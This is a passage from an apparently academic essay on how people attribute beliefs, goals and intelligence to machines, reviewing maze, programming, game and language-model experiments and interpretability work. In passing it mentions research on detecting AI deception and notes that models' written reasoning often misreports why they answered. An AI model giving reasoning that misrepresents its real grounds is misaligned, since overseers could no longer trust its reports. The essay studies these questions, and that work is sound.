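| Planned well and found the treat quickly | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Planned well but had to search for a long time | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Found the treat as if it had a hint | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Chose well, but the animation stopped early | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Chose badly, but the animation stopped early | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Wandered inefficiently | 1.1 | 1.3 |

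Participants also explained how they had decided. Two raters read the explanations without knowing the result of the analysis and agreed on how to classify 27 of the 30 people. They put 19 in the plan group and eight in the outcome group, the same eight whom the analysis had classified as judging by outcome. A typical answer from the outcome group was "Based on how long it took for the rat to find the treat".

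### What the people who judged by outcome were doing

Those eight people seem to be the kind of observers that critics of the judgement claim have in mind. When they couldn't see how the search ended, they rated a good choice and a bad one almost the same. When they could, a long search lowered even an excellent planner's rating by more than a point and a half. An observer could give ratings like these knowing only that finding the treat counts as success.

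But people who judge by outcome may still be taking the intentional stance. Kryven and colleagues suggest that they may have attributed the mouse's luck to a hidden skill, such as a good sense of smell. If so, they were taking the intentional stance, but they thought the lucky mouse knew more than the others. Their other explanation is that some people believe the world is just, and so assume that anyone who succeeds must deserve it.

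Neither explanation fits the later results very well. Kryven had people both solve mazes and rate others, and found that the weaker planners were more likely to judge by outcome. Perhaps they couldn't work out which route was best, so they had only the result to go on.

The outcome group gave the wandering mouse 1.3, although Kryven had made sure that it took no more steps than the other mice did on average, so they were also not just counting steps. They may have noticed it going over the same ground repeatedly, which anybody can see without asking what it wants.

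*Plans or Outcomes* (Kryven, Ullman and colleagues, 2021) reported three experiments with the same kind of task. Participants used both plans and outcomes, and they still judged the plans when they couldn't see the outcome. The weight they gave to plans and outcomes was related to their cognitive reflection, the ability to stop and check the first answer that comes to mind. Kryven and colleagues conclude that people judge by plans when they have enough context and mental capacity, and otherwise fall back on the outcome.

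If that is right, the judgement claim is probably least true of the most capable programs. The mazes were easy, and most of the people in Kryven's thesis could plan between one and five decisions ahead. Hardly anyone can plan Deep Blue's moves, so an ordinary spectator would have to judge it by whether it wins, as Yudkowsky judges Kasparov. This goes well beyond what the experiments tested, but their explanation implies it.

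A more basic limitation is that the experimenters supplied the mental description. Kryven told participants in the first experiment that the mouse wanted to reach the treat as quickly as possible, and that every dark square was equally likely to hide it. The ratings show that most people use the mouse's goal and ignorance when told about them. They don't show that people would have thought of these unprompted, or needed them to judge the mouse.

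### Reading the code

People in the maze experiments had to guess from a route how the mouse had planned it. In a later study, *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, Bigelow and Ullman (2025) let people see the program. They asked whether ordinary people share Block's view that how a machine produces its behaviour matters as well as what it does.

The researchers recruited 598 people online and taught them a simple programming language made of blocks. Some blocks move a robot forward or turn it, others check whether there is a path in some direction, and another repeats the blocks inside it. About 60 per cent of the participants said they had never programmed, but even they got about 95 per cent of the practice questions right. All the participants then watched pairs of videos of two programs attempting the same maze, with the code shown beside it, and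 chose the better program. In each pair, the programs either both solved the maze or both failed.

Bigelow and Ullman compared the programs on three measures. Action efficiency is higher when the robot reaches the goal in fewer actions, which anyone can judge from the video. Representation efficiency is higher when the program uses fewer blocks, regardless of what the program does. Generalization is the proportion of a large set of randomly generated mazes that the program can solve. The two programs in each pair differed on one measure and were equal or nearly equal on the others.

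A program of just five blocks generalizes very well, solving more than 90 per cent of the mazes that Bigelow and Ullman generated. It repeats one instruction: if there is a path to the left, turn left and step forward, and otherwise turn right. A list of moves could take the robot along the same route through one of those mazes but fail in nearly all the others. A viewer who saw only a video of that maze couldn't tell the two programs apart.

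In the second experiment, half of the participants chose the program that they thought would solve more mazes, instead of the better one. The figures are the percentages of choices that favoured the program with the higher score:

| Measure | First experiment: better program | Second experiment: better program | Second experiment: solves more mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action efficiency | 96 | 88 | 60 |
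| Representation efficiency | 89 | 66 | 44 |
| Generalization | 62 | 62 | 63 |

People preferred the more general program even though the robots' moves in the video gave no reason to prefer either, so they must have been responding to something in the code. This is a judgement from the design stance, because it requires some idea of what the instructions would do in another maze but no view about what the robot believes. It is also a forecast of results, so the critics who judge by mechanism and those who judge by performance could both cite it as support.

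The preference was not strong, though. Guessing would have produced 50 per cent, and people who were explicitly looking for the program that solves more mazes chose it only 63 per cent of the time. Bigelow and Ullman think this may be about the best that people could do with so little training. They also take the similarity between the two groups' results, 62 and 63 per cent, as a sign that people who chose the better program were judging how many mazes it could solve. But when they compared the groups pair by pair, the two did not reliably favour the same programs. They had expected a closer match, and suggest that people may have been estimating something slightly different, such as which program could solve more complicated mazes. So there is better evidence that people valued something in the code than that they valued its generality.

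Participants also never rated intelligence. They judged which program was better, and a program can be better without being more intelligent, for example because it is shorter and easier to read. In a further study with 300 people, Bigelow and Ullman replaced the word "program" with "agent" and found similar preferences. This answers the worry that people were thinking about code instead of the robot, but participants still weren't rating intelligence.

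A reviewer of the study suggested that people who see a clever program may be crediting the programmer. Bigelow and Ullman reply, as Block did, that it depends on the program. The wit of a machine's remark belongs to the programmer if somebody stored the remark in a table, but it can be the machine's own if the machine worked the remark out by general methods. This view is reasonable, but the experiment didn't ask participants whom they were crediting.

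The training may also have influenced the results, since participants had spent at least 15 minutes learning to pay attention to code. People who use a route planner or a language model never see its code, so they would first have to guess how it works.

In the maze experiments, only Kryven's participants rated intelligence, and they had been told what the mouse wanted. Bigelow and Ullman's participants could make their choices without any description of what the robot wanted. A better test of the judgement claim would ask two groups to rate agents' intelligence, and describe the agents' wants and beliefs to only one of them. If the other group rated the agents just as sensibly, and didn't supply the missing wants and beliefs themselves, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

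### Playing against a computer

People playing a competitive game have a practical reason to think about what their opponent is trying to do. For *Re-imaging the intentional stance* (2020), Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues scanned the brains of 24 students at the University of Birmingham as they played rock-paper-scissors. Earlier studies had usually compared a human opponent with a computer that followed simple rules and was not trying to win, which did not separate the effect of playing a human from the effect of playing an opponent who wants to win.

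Abu-Akel and colleagues separated them by telling the students that they had four opponents: a professional player, a person reading moves from a script, an artificial intelligence that could analyse the student's strategy, and a program that followed a script. All four were actually the same program making random moves. None of the students expressed any doubt about who they were playing, so differences in their brain activity must have come from what they believed about the opponent, not from how it played.

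When the students thought their opponent was choosing its moves freely, a network of brain regions became more active, whether they believed the opponent was a person or a computer. Much of this network was also active in a separate task in which they read stories about people with false beliefs. Believing the opponent was a person rather than a computer changed activity only in a smaller part of the network, mainly on the right side of the brain. Abu-Akel and colleagues think this difference reflects a habit of attributing intentions to people even when it doesn't help, as with the person reading a script.

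In the imitation game, an interrogator may take the intentional stance toward a program because she thinks it is a person. The students in Birmingham believed that they were playing a computer and seem to have taken the stance anyway. But the study gives little evidence about whether they needed to, or whether they considered the computer intelligent. The freely playing opponents were also supposed to be the skilful ones, a professional and a program that could analyse strategies, so the students may have been responding to skill as much as to intention. Activity in brain regions that people use for thinking about beliefs is also only indirect evidence that these 24 students were thinking about beliefs.

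Terada and Yamada (2017), in *Mind-Reading and Behavior-Reading against Agents with and without Anthropomorphic Features*, found that people don't always treat a computer opponent as having beliefs and goals. They use "mind-reading" for predicting someone's actions from an inner state such as an intention, and "behaviour-reading" for learning which action follows which situation. If a man is thirsty, a mind-reader can predict that he will put coins in a vending machine, turn on a tap or even boil seawater, depending on where he is, while a behaviour-reader can predict only what she has seen him do before.

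In their main experiment, 85 students at Gifu University in Japan played a coin-matching game against a person, a laptop, a bear-like robot or a small humanoid robot called NAO. Each game had six rounds, and the last was worth twenty times as much as the others. In the first three games the opponent kept to an obvious pattern, such as heads every time. In the other twelve it kept to a pattern for five rounds and always broke it in the sixth, so a student who noticed this could start to profit from it.

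Students tended to look for the new rule and exploit it when they played the machines, but to vary their choices when they played the person, as a player should if she expects the opponent to change tactics again. All the opponents followed the same procedure, so the difference came from how they looked. Behaviour-reading worked better, because the opponent never changed again. The students could predict a simple machine from its habits, as Skinner had hoped to predict animals, but this doesn't affect the prediction claim, which is about programs too complex to predict that way. The students also may not have been reading the person's mind, and may just have thought that people are less regular than machines.

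### Intelligence without a mind

Terada and Yamada also ran a smaller study that bears more directly on the judgement claim than the game does. They showed 25 students videos of the same four agents and asked them to rate the agents on descriptions such as "is intelligent", "has a mind" and "is goal-directed". They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which ratings tend to rise and fall together.

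"Is intelligent" and "has a mind" fell into different groups of qualities. Being intelligent was grouped with thinking logically, being knowledgeable, being able to make decisions and, less strongly, being goal-directed, while having a mind was grouped with being emotional and not being mechanical. The students rated the laptop higher than the bear on the qualities that go with intelligence, but their ratings of the two did not differ significantly on the qualities that go with having a mind.

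We would expect this result if people can judge a machine intelligent without thinking it has a mind. But it doesn't support the stronger view that they can do so without attributing knowledge and goals to the machine, since those were among the qualities associated with intelligence. In this respect the students resemble the dispatcher's colleague, who thinks a detour is clever only if the planner had a reason for it but can still doubt that the planner has a mind.

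Twenty-five people rating four agents is very little data for a factor analysis of about twenty descriptions. One of the four agents was a human, who scored highest on everything, and this alone would make many of the ratings correlate. A correlation between intelligence and another quality also doesn't show that people use that quality to judge intelligence. A student might first have decided that the laptop was intelligent and then assumed that it was knowledgeable.

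Judgements about minds also depend a good deal on appearance. Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese (2016), in *Seeing Minds in Others*, showed 160 people online a series of faces that changed in small steps from a mechanical robot to a humanoid robot, and then to a person. People rated how much each one seemed to have a mind, and whether it would feel pain after a fall or make interesting conversation. The ratings barely changed as the mechanical robot became more humanoid, and rose only when human features began to appear. Turing hid the machine from the interrogator so that its looks wouldn't count, and these results suggest he was right to. Martini and colleagues didn't ask about intelligence, so we can't tell whether ratings of it would have followed the same pattern.

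People can credit a language model with some mental qualities and not others. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming distinguished people's views about ChatGPT's knowledge and reasoning from their views about its feelings. A single question about whether it "has a mind" would combine the two. But nearly everybody in the debate agrees that one can call a program intelligent without thinking that it feels anything. They disagree about whether one can do so without crediting it with knowledge and goals. To test that, an experimenter would need to measure views about knowledge separately from views about reasoning, instead of combining them in one question.

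Weizenbaum said that his secretary wanted to be alone with ELIZA, a program that worked mostly by finding a keyword in what the user had typed and turning the sentence into a question or remark. This is the usual example of people crediting a program with too much, but it is Weizenbaum's own account of one person, and it doesn't show that she thought ELIZA was clever. Someone may confide in a program, as in a diary, without having any opinion about how intelligent it is.

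### Whether an explanation lowers the rating

Turing expected people to be less inclined to call a machine intelligent once they had found out its rules. Some of the results above bear on this, though none of these experimenters set out to test it.

The students in Birmingham showed less activity in brain regions associated with thinking about other minds when they believed their opponent was following a script. They didn't know what was in the script, so they hadn't found out the rules in Turing's sense, but believing that fixed rules existed was enough to reduce this activity. The belief also had an effect when they thought the opponent was human, which suggests that people react to rule-following itself and not only to machines. This was a change in brain activity, though, and the students might have rated the opponent equally intelligent either way.

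In Terada and Yamada's study, the more an agent was rated as acting according to predefined rules, the less it was rated as having a mind. Rule-following was not clearly related to the group of descriptions that included "is intelligent". The group of descriptions about unpredictability was moderately related to both, and more closely to having a mind. If this small study is any guide, Turing's remark may apply more to our willingness to see a mind in a machine than to our willingness to call it intelligent.

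Bigelow and Ullman's results suggest that the effect of an explanation depends on what it reveals. Their participants could see exactly how both robots worked, and they still preferred one to the other. Learning that a program is general might raise people's opinion of it, while learning that it is a list of prepared moves might lower it. That would be sensible, and it is how White ought to respond when she learns why the program took her knight. But all the participants saw the code before they chose, so the experiment can't show whether seeing it changed anyone's mind.

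Experimenters could test the AI effect directly by asking people to rate a program's intelligence, explaining how it works, and asking them to rate it again. A second group would read something irrelevant between the two ratings, in case people lose enthusiasm for any program on a second look. Some programs would use a general method and others would follow a list, but all would behave the same way on the screen. If the ratings fell for both kinds, people would be marking programs down simply for being mechanical. If they fell only for the programs that follow a list, people would be correcting a mistake about what those programs could do.

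## Whether attributing beliefs to language models predicts what they do

Psychologists can test the judgement claim by asking people to rate agents, but testing the prediction claim requires attributing beliefs to a program and checking whether the resulting predictions come true. Frankish tried this informally when he asked ChatGPT where Balzac was married and checked whether its later answers agreed with its first. Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran a systematic test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave each of nine language models 24,000 prompts, then tried to predict some of each model's answers from its other answers by assuming that the model had a degree of belief about each case.

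### One hidden number for each case

Every case involved something uncertain that was either true or false. There were 500 cases in each of three subjects:

- Kidney disease. The model read a patient's profile from a US national health survey, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. One profile described a 70-year-old man of normal weight without high blood pressure or diabetes.
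- Werewolf, a party game in which some players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them. The model read a transcript of a game, and the unknown was whether a particular player was a werewolf.
- Social science. The model read a description of a survey experiment, and the unknown was whether the average response was higher in one condition than in the other.

Smolin and Wilder gave each model 16 separate prompts about each case. In three, they asked how likely something was, such as the patient having a disease. The model had to answer with a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or by choosing one of five ranges. In the other 13, they asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these left the model to decide how likely the disease had to be to justify screening. Four gave a threshold, such as a 20 per cent chance, four offered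 a bet, and four specified how much worse it would be to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one.

Their hypothesis was that a single number, z, lies behind all 16 answers. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill, the player is a werewolf, and so on. Nobody can observe z directly, so an observer has to infer it from some of the answers before using it to predict the others. For yes-or-no decisions, this formula connects belief to choice:

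log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × log(z / (1 − z))

Here p is the probability that the model chooses to act, for example by recommending screening. The fraction z / (1 − z) expresses the belief as odds, so a belief of 75 per cent becomes odds of three to one. Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β for each prompt from the model's answers about other cases. These two numbers determine a threshold, the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to act or not. A larger β means its choices change more sharply around that threshold.

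They required β to be positive. This forces z to affect decisions as a belief should, because a stronger belief that a patient is ill can then only make the model more likely to recommend screening. Without some such restriction, success would mean very little, because a single number can encode any behaviour. It could work like a page number in a book that lists every possible combination of 16 answers.

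### A bet at two to one

Suppose a model estimates a 60 per cent chance that a patient has kidney disease. Another prompt offers it a bet on the same patient that gains two points if he has the disease and loses one if he doesn't. The model declines, even though the bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average by its own estimate and would be worth taking at any probability above one third.

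We might conclude that the model never really believed the 60 per cent. Smolin and Wilder discuss a similar case and suggest that the model may instead have a belief but not convert it into bets as the stated payoffs require. Suppose its answers about other patients show that it starts accepting such bets only at about 70 per cent, and that β is 3. The formula then gives it a 21 per cent chance of accepting at 60 per cent, and an 83 per cent chance at 80 per cent. An observer who knew this could predict that it would probably decline this bet and accept one on a patient it considered more likely to be ill. With a threshold of one third, as the payoffs imply, it would have had a 96 per cent chance of accepting this bet.

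Some of the weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same decision when the prompt described it as a threshold or in terms of how bad mistakes would be. Smolin and Wilder don't say whether this is irrational, since a cautious person might also avoid bets. In the strongest models, these differences largely disappeared. An observer who allows for a model's caution about bets still predicts its choices from what it believes, like the chess player who knows that a program looks only three moves ahead.

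### How accurate the predictions were

Smolin and Wilder used about 80 per cent of the cases to fit and tune the formula, and tested it on the rest. They predicted a model's decisions from its three answers about likelihood, and also predicted the answers from the decisions. One of their measures, the concordance index, uses pairs of patients in which the model recommended only one for screening. It is the proportion of pairs that the predictions put in the right order, and guessing would score 0.5. For highly capable models, the index was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers.

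The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, and accuracy generally rose with a model's score on an index of capabilities. Dennett would expect this, since a more capable model more often acts sensibly given what it believes. Unlike in chess, it doesn't matter if the model is cleverer than the observer, because she takes the estimate from the model's own answers and doesn't need to know what a good estimate would be.

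Smolin and Wilder also ran a harder test, of whether the observer could predict responses to a kind of instruction she had never seen the model follow. They built the threshold stated or implied by each prompt into the formula, instead of estimating a separate one. They fitted the formula to two of the three ways of presenting a decision and tested it on the third, then did the same with the three subjects. Finally, they tested it on decisions where both the presentation and the subject were new. For the most capable models, the predictions still put nearly all pairs in the right order and accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. So an observer who had never seen one of these models bet, and had studied only its answers about patients and surveys, could predict its bets about a player in a game of Werewolf after seeing some of its other answers about that player. For weaker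 models, the predictions were much less accurate than in the original test.

The observer may not need many answers. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive success she could get from all the other answers together. To predict what such a model will decide in cases like these, a user can ask it for its estimate of the relevant probability.

These results are much better evidence than Frankish's trial, because the observer couldn't have predicted the answers just by knowing whether each patient was ill. The model might have had good reason to think a sick patient was healthy, so the observer needed to know the model's own estimate.

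However, all the prompts told the model to give its reasoning before its answer, so a capable model may have written down a probability and compared it with the threshold. If so, its consistency came partly from repeating that explicit calculation. Smolin and Wilder say that the stronger models came closer to behaving as if they followed such a procedure. This needn't count against attributing beliefs to the models, since people who act on an estimate they have written down also believe it. But it makes these cases unusually favourable for predicting behaviour from beliefs, because most of what we want to predict about a program doesn't depend on comparing two numbers.

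### Goals that the prompt supplies

Smolin and Wilder mainly tested one half of the intentional stance, the attribution of beliefs. When a model takes a bet, we can assume it is trying to gain points because the points were given in the prompt. The prompt that only asks whether to screen the patient is a partial exception. The threshold estimated for it reflects how heavily the model weighs missing a disease against ordering an unnecessary test, although the general aim still comes from the task.

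Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why fixing the goals makes the experiment much easier. An observer who knows any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can often work out the third. She can usually assume that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, she may be unsure of both the beliefs and the goals, so many combinations will fit the same behaviour. Smolin and Wilder avoided this difficulty by writing the goals into the prompts.

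Suppose a coding agent is looking for a missing settings file and finds an old version with somebody else's changes. Its instructions don't mention this situation. To predict whether it will overwrite the file or ask first, the programmer needs to know how much weight it gives to finishing quickly and to preserving other people's work. An experiment in which the prompt states how bad each mistake would be is little help to her, because it doesn't test how the agent weighs the two when it hasn't been told.

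### What the experiment compared

Smolin and Wilder show that attributing beliefs to language models is useful for prediction, but not that it is necessary. They compared their formula only with two more elaborate versions of it, one with a second hidden number and one with a more flexible relation between belief and choice. Neither made detectably better predictions. They didn't compare the formula with a method that doesn't use beliefs.

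One such method would be to predict the model's recommendation directly from the patient's age, weight and blood pressure. Another would be to give the model the same prompt again. The answers were partly random, so a second run wouldn't always match the first, but it might still predict better than the formula. Smolin and Wilder anticipate this objection, replying that an ordinary statistical predictor needs examples of each new kind of decision, while theirs can handle kinds it has never seen. That is a real advantage, but they argue for it without running the comparison.

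An engineer using the design stance might predict the model's behavior as well as Smolin and Wilder do, but her method is not a real alternative to theirs. She knows that developers trained the model to follow instructions, so she predicts that it will apply a stated threshold to whatever probability it reports. She would then be using the reported probability exactly as Smolin and Wilder use z.

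A more distinctive alternative compares language models to libraries or printing presses. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, say that people who deny that models have beliefs, desires and intentions need to explain the models' behaviour equally well in some other way. They develop one attempt, bibliotechnism, on which a model only passes on what people have already written, and its text gets its meaning from theirs. Even new sentences can get their meaning this way. A simple program that swapped one name for another in a sentence about Shakespeare's birth might print "Plato was born in 1564". The sentence is false, but it means something because the name and the structure both came from human writing.

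New names are harder for bibliotechnism to explain. Suppose the coding agent creates a file, calls it Bramble, and later reports that Bramble contains an error. Nobody whose writing the model learned from used that name for that file, so the name can't have inherited its reference from them. If the agent intended the name to refer to the file, that would explain why it does. Lederman and Mahowald argue that if interpretivism is true, examples of new reference are evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. A defender of bibliotechnism could answer that "Bramble" refers to the file because the computer stores the file under that name and the programmer reads it that way. This seems right for files, but it wouldn't explain a name for something that no other person or system had labelled.

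Lederman and Mahowald's argument concerns explanation more than prediction. It does suggest that rivals to the intentional stance still need a way to predict behaviour, because an observer can't work out which bets a model will take by comparing it to a library. But Lederman and Mahowald also point out that, under interpretivism, very simple creatures can have beliefs and desires, and a system doesn't need to be intelligent or conscious to have them. Somebody could therefore accept that a model's beliefs predict its behaviour and still have to decide whether the behaviour was intelligent.

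### Beliefs that change with the conversation

A prediction based on a belief fails if the belief changes before the system acts. People change their minds too, but usually in response to evidence. Smith and colleagues think language models' beliefs depend much more on context than people's or animals' beliefs do, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

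In one example, Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen. They found it very difficult to make Gemini give up this identity, although convincing evidence that it couldn't be Qwen sometimes worked. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. When other prompts gave it an elaborate fictional role, telling it that it could stop roleplaying was nearly always enough to make it identify itself correctly. They conclude that the first prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself.

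Their comparison is a sensible way to distinguish a belief from a performance, because it looks at what it takes to make the model stop, but it isn't decisive. Telling a model to pretend also implies that it has another identity to return to, while telling a model that it *is* Qwen gives it no instruction to pretend that it could later drop. The difference might therefore come from obedience rather than belief. Someone who only wants to predict what Gemini will say about itself hardly needs to know which explanation is right, as long as she knows what the prompt said.

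Even without a misleading prompt, the same model can reach different beliefs about the same case. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each of 30 cases five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. When they used a model's answers after one piece of reasoning to predict its answers after another, the predictions were usually better than chance but generally less accurate than predictions based on the same reasoning.

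It may be a mistake to ask what a language model believes without specifying the conversation. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest that each session might produce a separate agent. On this view, if a user asks for poetry on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday, Tuesday's agent would want to win at chess and have no interest in poetry. Attributing beliefs and desires to each session's agent would be enough for a programmer who needs to predict only that session. But she could carry over much less to other sessions, and Dennett required that the intentional stance predict a believer's behaviour voluminously as well as reliably.

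They also suggest that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its inconsistent answers are lies. This could be true in some cases, but as a general defence it resembles supposing that the boy at the lemonade stand gave the wrong change on purpose. If we can explain every inconsistency as a lie, no pattern of answers could show that the model lacks a stable belief. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, takes a simpler view. He thinks a model probably has no stable belief about a matter if its answer depends on how we ask the question, and he compares this to cases where people only half believe something. If it consistently gives the same wrong answer, he thinks we have evidence of a false belief.

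A model's statements can also conflict with its actions. Smolin and Wilder cite Pal and colleagues, who argue that models' stated confidence does not match what they do. Smolin and Wilder's own results suggest that this mismatch is smaller in more capable models, but the "actions" in their experiment were also answers to prompts, with no real patients or penalties. Smith and colleagues describe the lack of separate actions as a general difficulty with chatbots. If a person says that the ice is safe but refuses to step on it, we can give more weight to the refusal. If a chatbot makes two conflicting statements, there is no action to show which one it believes. An agent that edits files and runs programs gives observers better evidence, because they can compare its reports with the changes it made.

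### Evidence from inside the model

All the evidence so far comes from behaviour, so it bears most directly on interpretivism. If having a belief means being predictable as something that has it, Smolin and Wilder have measured part of what it is to have a belief. They don't claim to have settled that question, and they accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. A hospital spreadsheet that calculated a risk of kidney disease and compared it with a threshold would also do extremely well on the kidney prompts, if somebody connected it to them, but it couldn't handle werewolves and surveys as well, which the language models can.

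Representationalists hold that a system believes something only if it has an internal state that represents that thing and helps cause the system's behavior in the right way. On this view, having a belief is like having a virus, in that it depends on what is inside the system. Representationalists therefore treat accurate predictions as at most indirect evidence that a language model has beliefs, and think researchers need to look inside the model.

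Goldstein and Levinstein use Othello-GPT as their main example. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained this small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to produce mostly legal moves. The researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

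The probe's success doesn't show that Othello-GPT keeps track of the board. Its internal activity might contain only the list of moves, and a probe that had learned the rules could reconstruct the board from that. To rule this out, Li and colleagues altered the activity that seemed to represent a square, so that a black piece became a white one. The model's predictions about which moves could come next then changed to match the altered board, even for positions that no legal game could reach. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the model uses its representation of the board, though they mention evidence that it also relies on a patchwork of simpler rules.

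Researchers have done similar work on much larger models. When they traced the activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote poetry, they found that it activated features for a rhyming word before it wrote the line leading up to that word. This looks like planning, and it would be hard to discover from the finished poem. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world.

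A system can represent something without believing it, just as people can imagine that Napoleon won at Waterloo. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, a system with beliefs must also have stable dispositions to act on them, and they consider it an open question whether language models do. Coding agents are the most promising case, because they divide a task into parts, test their work and try something else when a plan fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein have three doubts about these agents. The agents' goals come from users, they often start each session without memory of earlier ones, and their training may have left them with competing tendencies instead of a unified set of desires.

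The doubt about where the goals come from is the weakest. The dispatcher can want to get the parcels delivered by noon even though his manager told him to. He probably has his own reasons for following the instruction, and perhaps an agent has none, but that concerns why the agent has the goal, not whether it has one. The lack of memory and the competing tendencies are more serious because they directly limit what an observer can predict.

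Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to find it easier than interpretivists to settle whether language models have beliefs, because researchers have complete access to a model's internal activity but only limited evidence about its behaviour. The two camps could also disagree about the same model. Smith and colleagues, who accept a version of interpretivism, allow that a system might be well described in terms of beliefs even if nobody could easily find internal representations of them. An interpretivist would say that this system has beliefs, while a representationalist would deny it. Block's lookup table is an extreme example of such a system.

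### Keeping a log of a model's thoughts

Chalmers proposes a research programme called propositional interpretability, which aims to explain what an AI system does by finding attitudes such as belief and desire in its internal workings. He argues that we need to know which proposition a system is representing and what attitude it takes to that proposition, not just which concepts are involved. If a programmer knows only that a coding agent's activity involves the concepts *file* and *delete*, she can't tell whether the agent believes that somebody has deleted the file or intends to delete it.

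Chalmers's long-term goal is a "thought log", a running list of a system's most important attitudes. The log of a chess program might record that its goal is to win, that it assigns a 0.8 probability to winning if it makes a certain queen move, and that it therefore adopts the goal of making that move. He expects the work to take decades. To avoid arguments about whether AI systems have minds, he lets the log contain generalised attitudes, which even a thermostat can have. These serve much the same purpose as his quasi-beliefs, except that researchers would look for them inside the system as well as in its behaviour.

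Existing methods provide parts of such a log. Researchers can edit a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the edited model will then tell people to fly to Rome to see it, as something with a false belief would. But when the model is given a sentence about a tower in Rome and has to fill in the name, it doesn't supply "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers takes this as a sign that the method hasn't found a robust representation of the proposition. Another method found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified it, the model kept mentioning the bridge, but the feature is a concept of the bridge, not a belief about it. The written reasoning that many models produce is already in sentences and may mention goals, but it often misreports why the model gave its answer.

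Most of these methods look for something like beliefs, and Chalmers says it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals. A probe for the Othello board works because its designers know which squares are black and can train it on the right answers, but they have no such answers for a model's goals. Evidence from inside models therefore doesn't identify a model's goals, and neither did Smolin and Wilder's experiment, which supplied the goals instead of discovering them.

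### Whether a thought log would replace the stance

Whether researchers could read a model's beliefs directly from its activity, without taking the intentional stance, depends on how they decide what an internal state represents. Chalmers describes two principles that theories of mental content commonly use. Under one of them, a state represents whatever it carries information about. Researchers can apply this principle to things that aren't agents, such as tree rings, which carry information about rainfall. But tree rings don't believe anything, so this principle alone doesn't identify beliefs.

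On the other principle, what a state represents depends on how the system uses it. Researchers applied this principle when they altered Othello-GPT's internal activity and found that it chose moves that suited the altered board. Calling those moves suitable assumes that the model was meant to produce legal moves. That assumption can come from the design stance, because the researchers had trained the model on legal games. With a general-purpose agent, they would have to ask what it was trying to achieve and what it would have to believe for its actions to serve that goal. Chalmers thinks this kind of link between belief, desire and action is plausibly part of what it is to believe and desire. If he is right, researchers must use some of the intentional stance's reasoning to label an internal state as a belief.

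Chalmers compares interpreting a language model to a problem that the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974. Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Donald Davidson had posed a similar problem in which the interpreter knows only how the man behaves. Lewis's interpreter has far more evidence but is still looking for beliefs and desires. Researchers who study a model's activity are in the same position as Lewis's interpreter, except that they can actually obtain nearly all the facts.

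People with a thought log would use it much as White uses her assumptions about the chess program. A programmer who read that the agent's goal was to restore the settings, and that it judged the old file to be missing, would predict that it was about to write a new one. She would be taking the intentional stance with better evidence than the agent's behaviour alone could provide.

She could avoid the stance only by predicting from the algorithm itself, without asking what its states were about. Chalmers accepts that algorithmic explanations will often predict a system's behaviour better than explanations in terms of beliefs and goals. He defends explanations of the second kind because people can understand them, they give the system's reasons, and they capture generalisations that a list of computations would miss. As with the second copy of the chess program, the stance then matters more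 for explanation than for prediction, at least to a company that can run the model and see what it does. A user who has only the conversation still has to ask what the model takes to be true in order to predict its replies.
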